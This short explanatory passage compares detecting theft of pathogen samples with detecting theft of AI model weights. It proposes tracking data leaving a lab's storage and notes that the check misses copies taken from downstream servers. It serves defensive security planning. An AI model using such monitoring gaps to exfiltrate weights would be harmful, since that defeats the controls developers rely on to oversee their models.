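Counting vials can also miss a theft, because germs multiply. A thief could take 1,000 bacteria from a vial and leave the vial in the freezer, so the count would still be right. If the bacteria double every 30 minutes under good conditions, the thief could have about a billion of them ten hours later. This is one reason the absence of reported thefts in 2024 is only modest evidence that none occurred.

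Model weights are harder still, because a thief takes a complete copy and leaves the original unchanged. A lab would do better to measure how much data leaves its storage. If it sends a one-terabyte model to 50 approved servers in a week, its storage should have sent out 50 terabytes, so a reading of 51 would suggest an extra copy. To notice the difference, the lab needs records accurate to within 2% and has to know about every legitimate transfer. The check would miss a thief who copied the model from one of the 50 servers, so the lab would also have to measure what leaves those.
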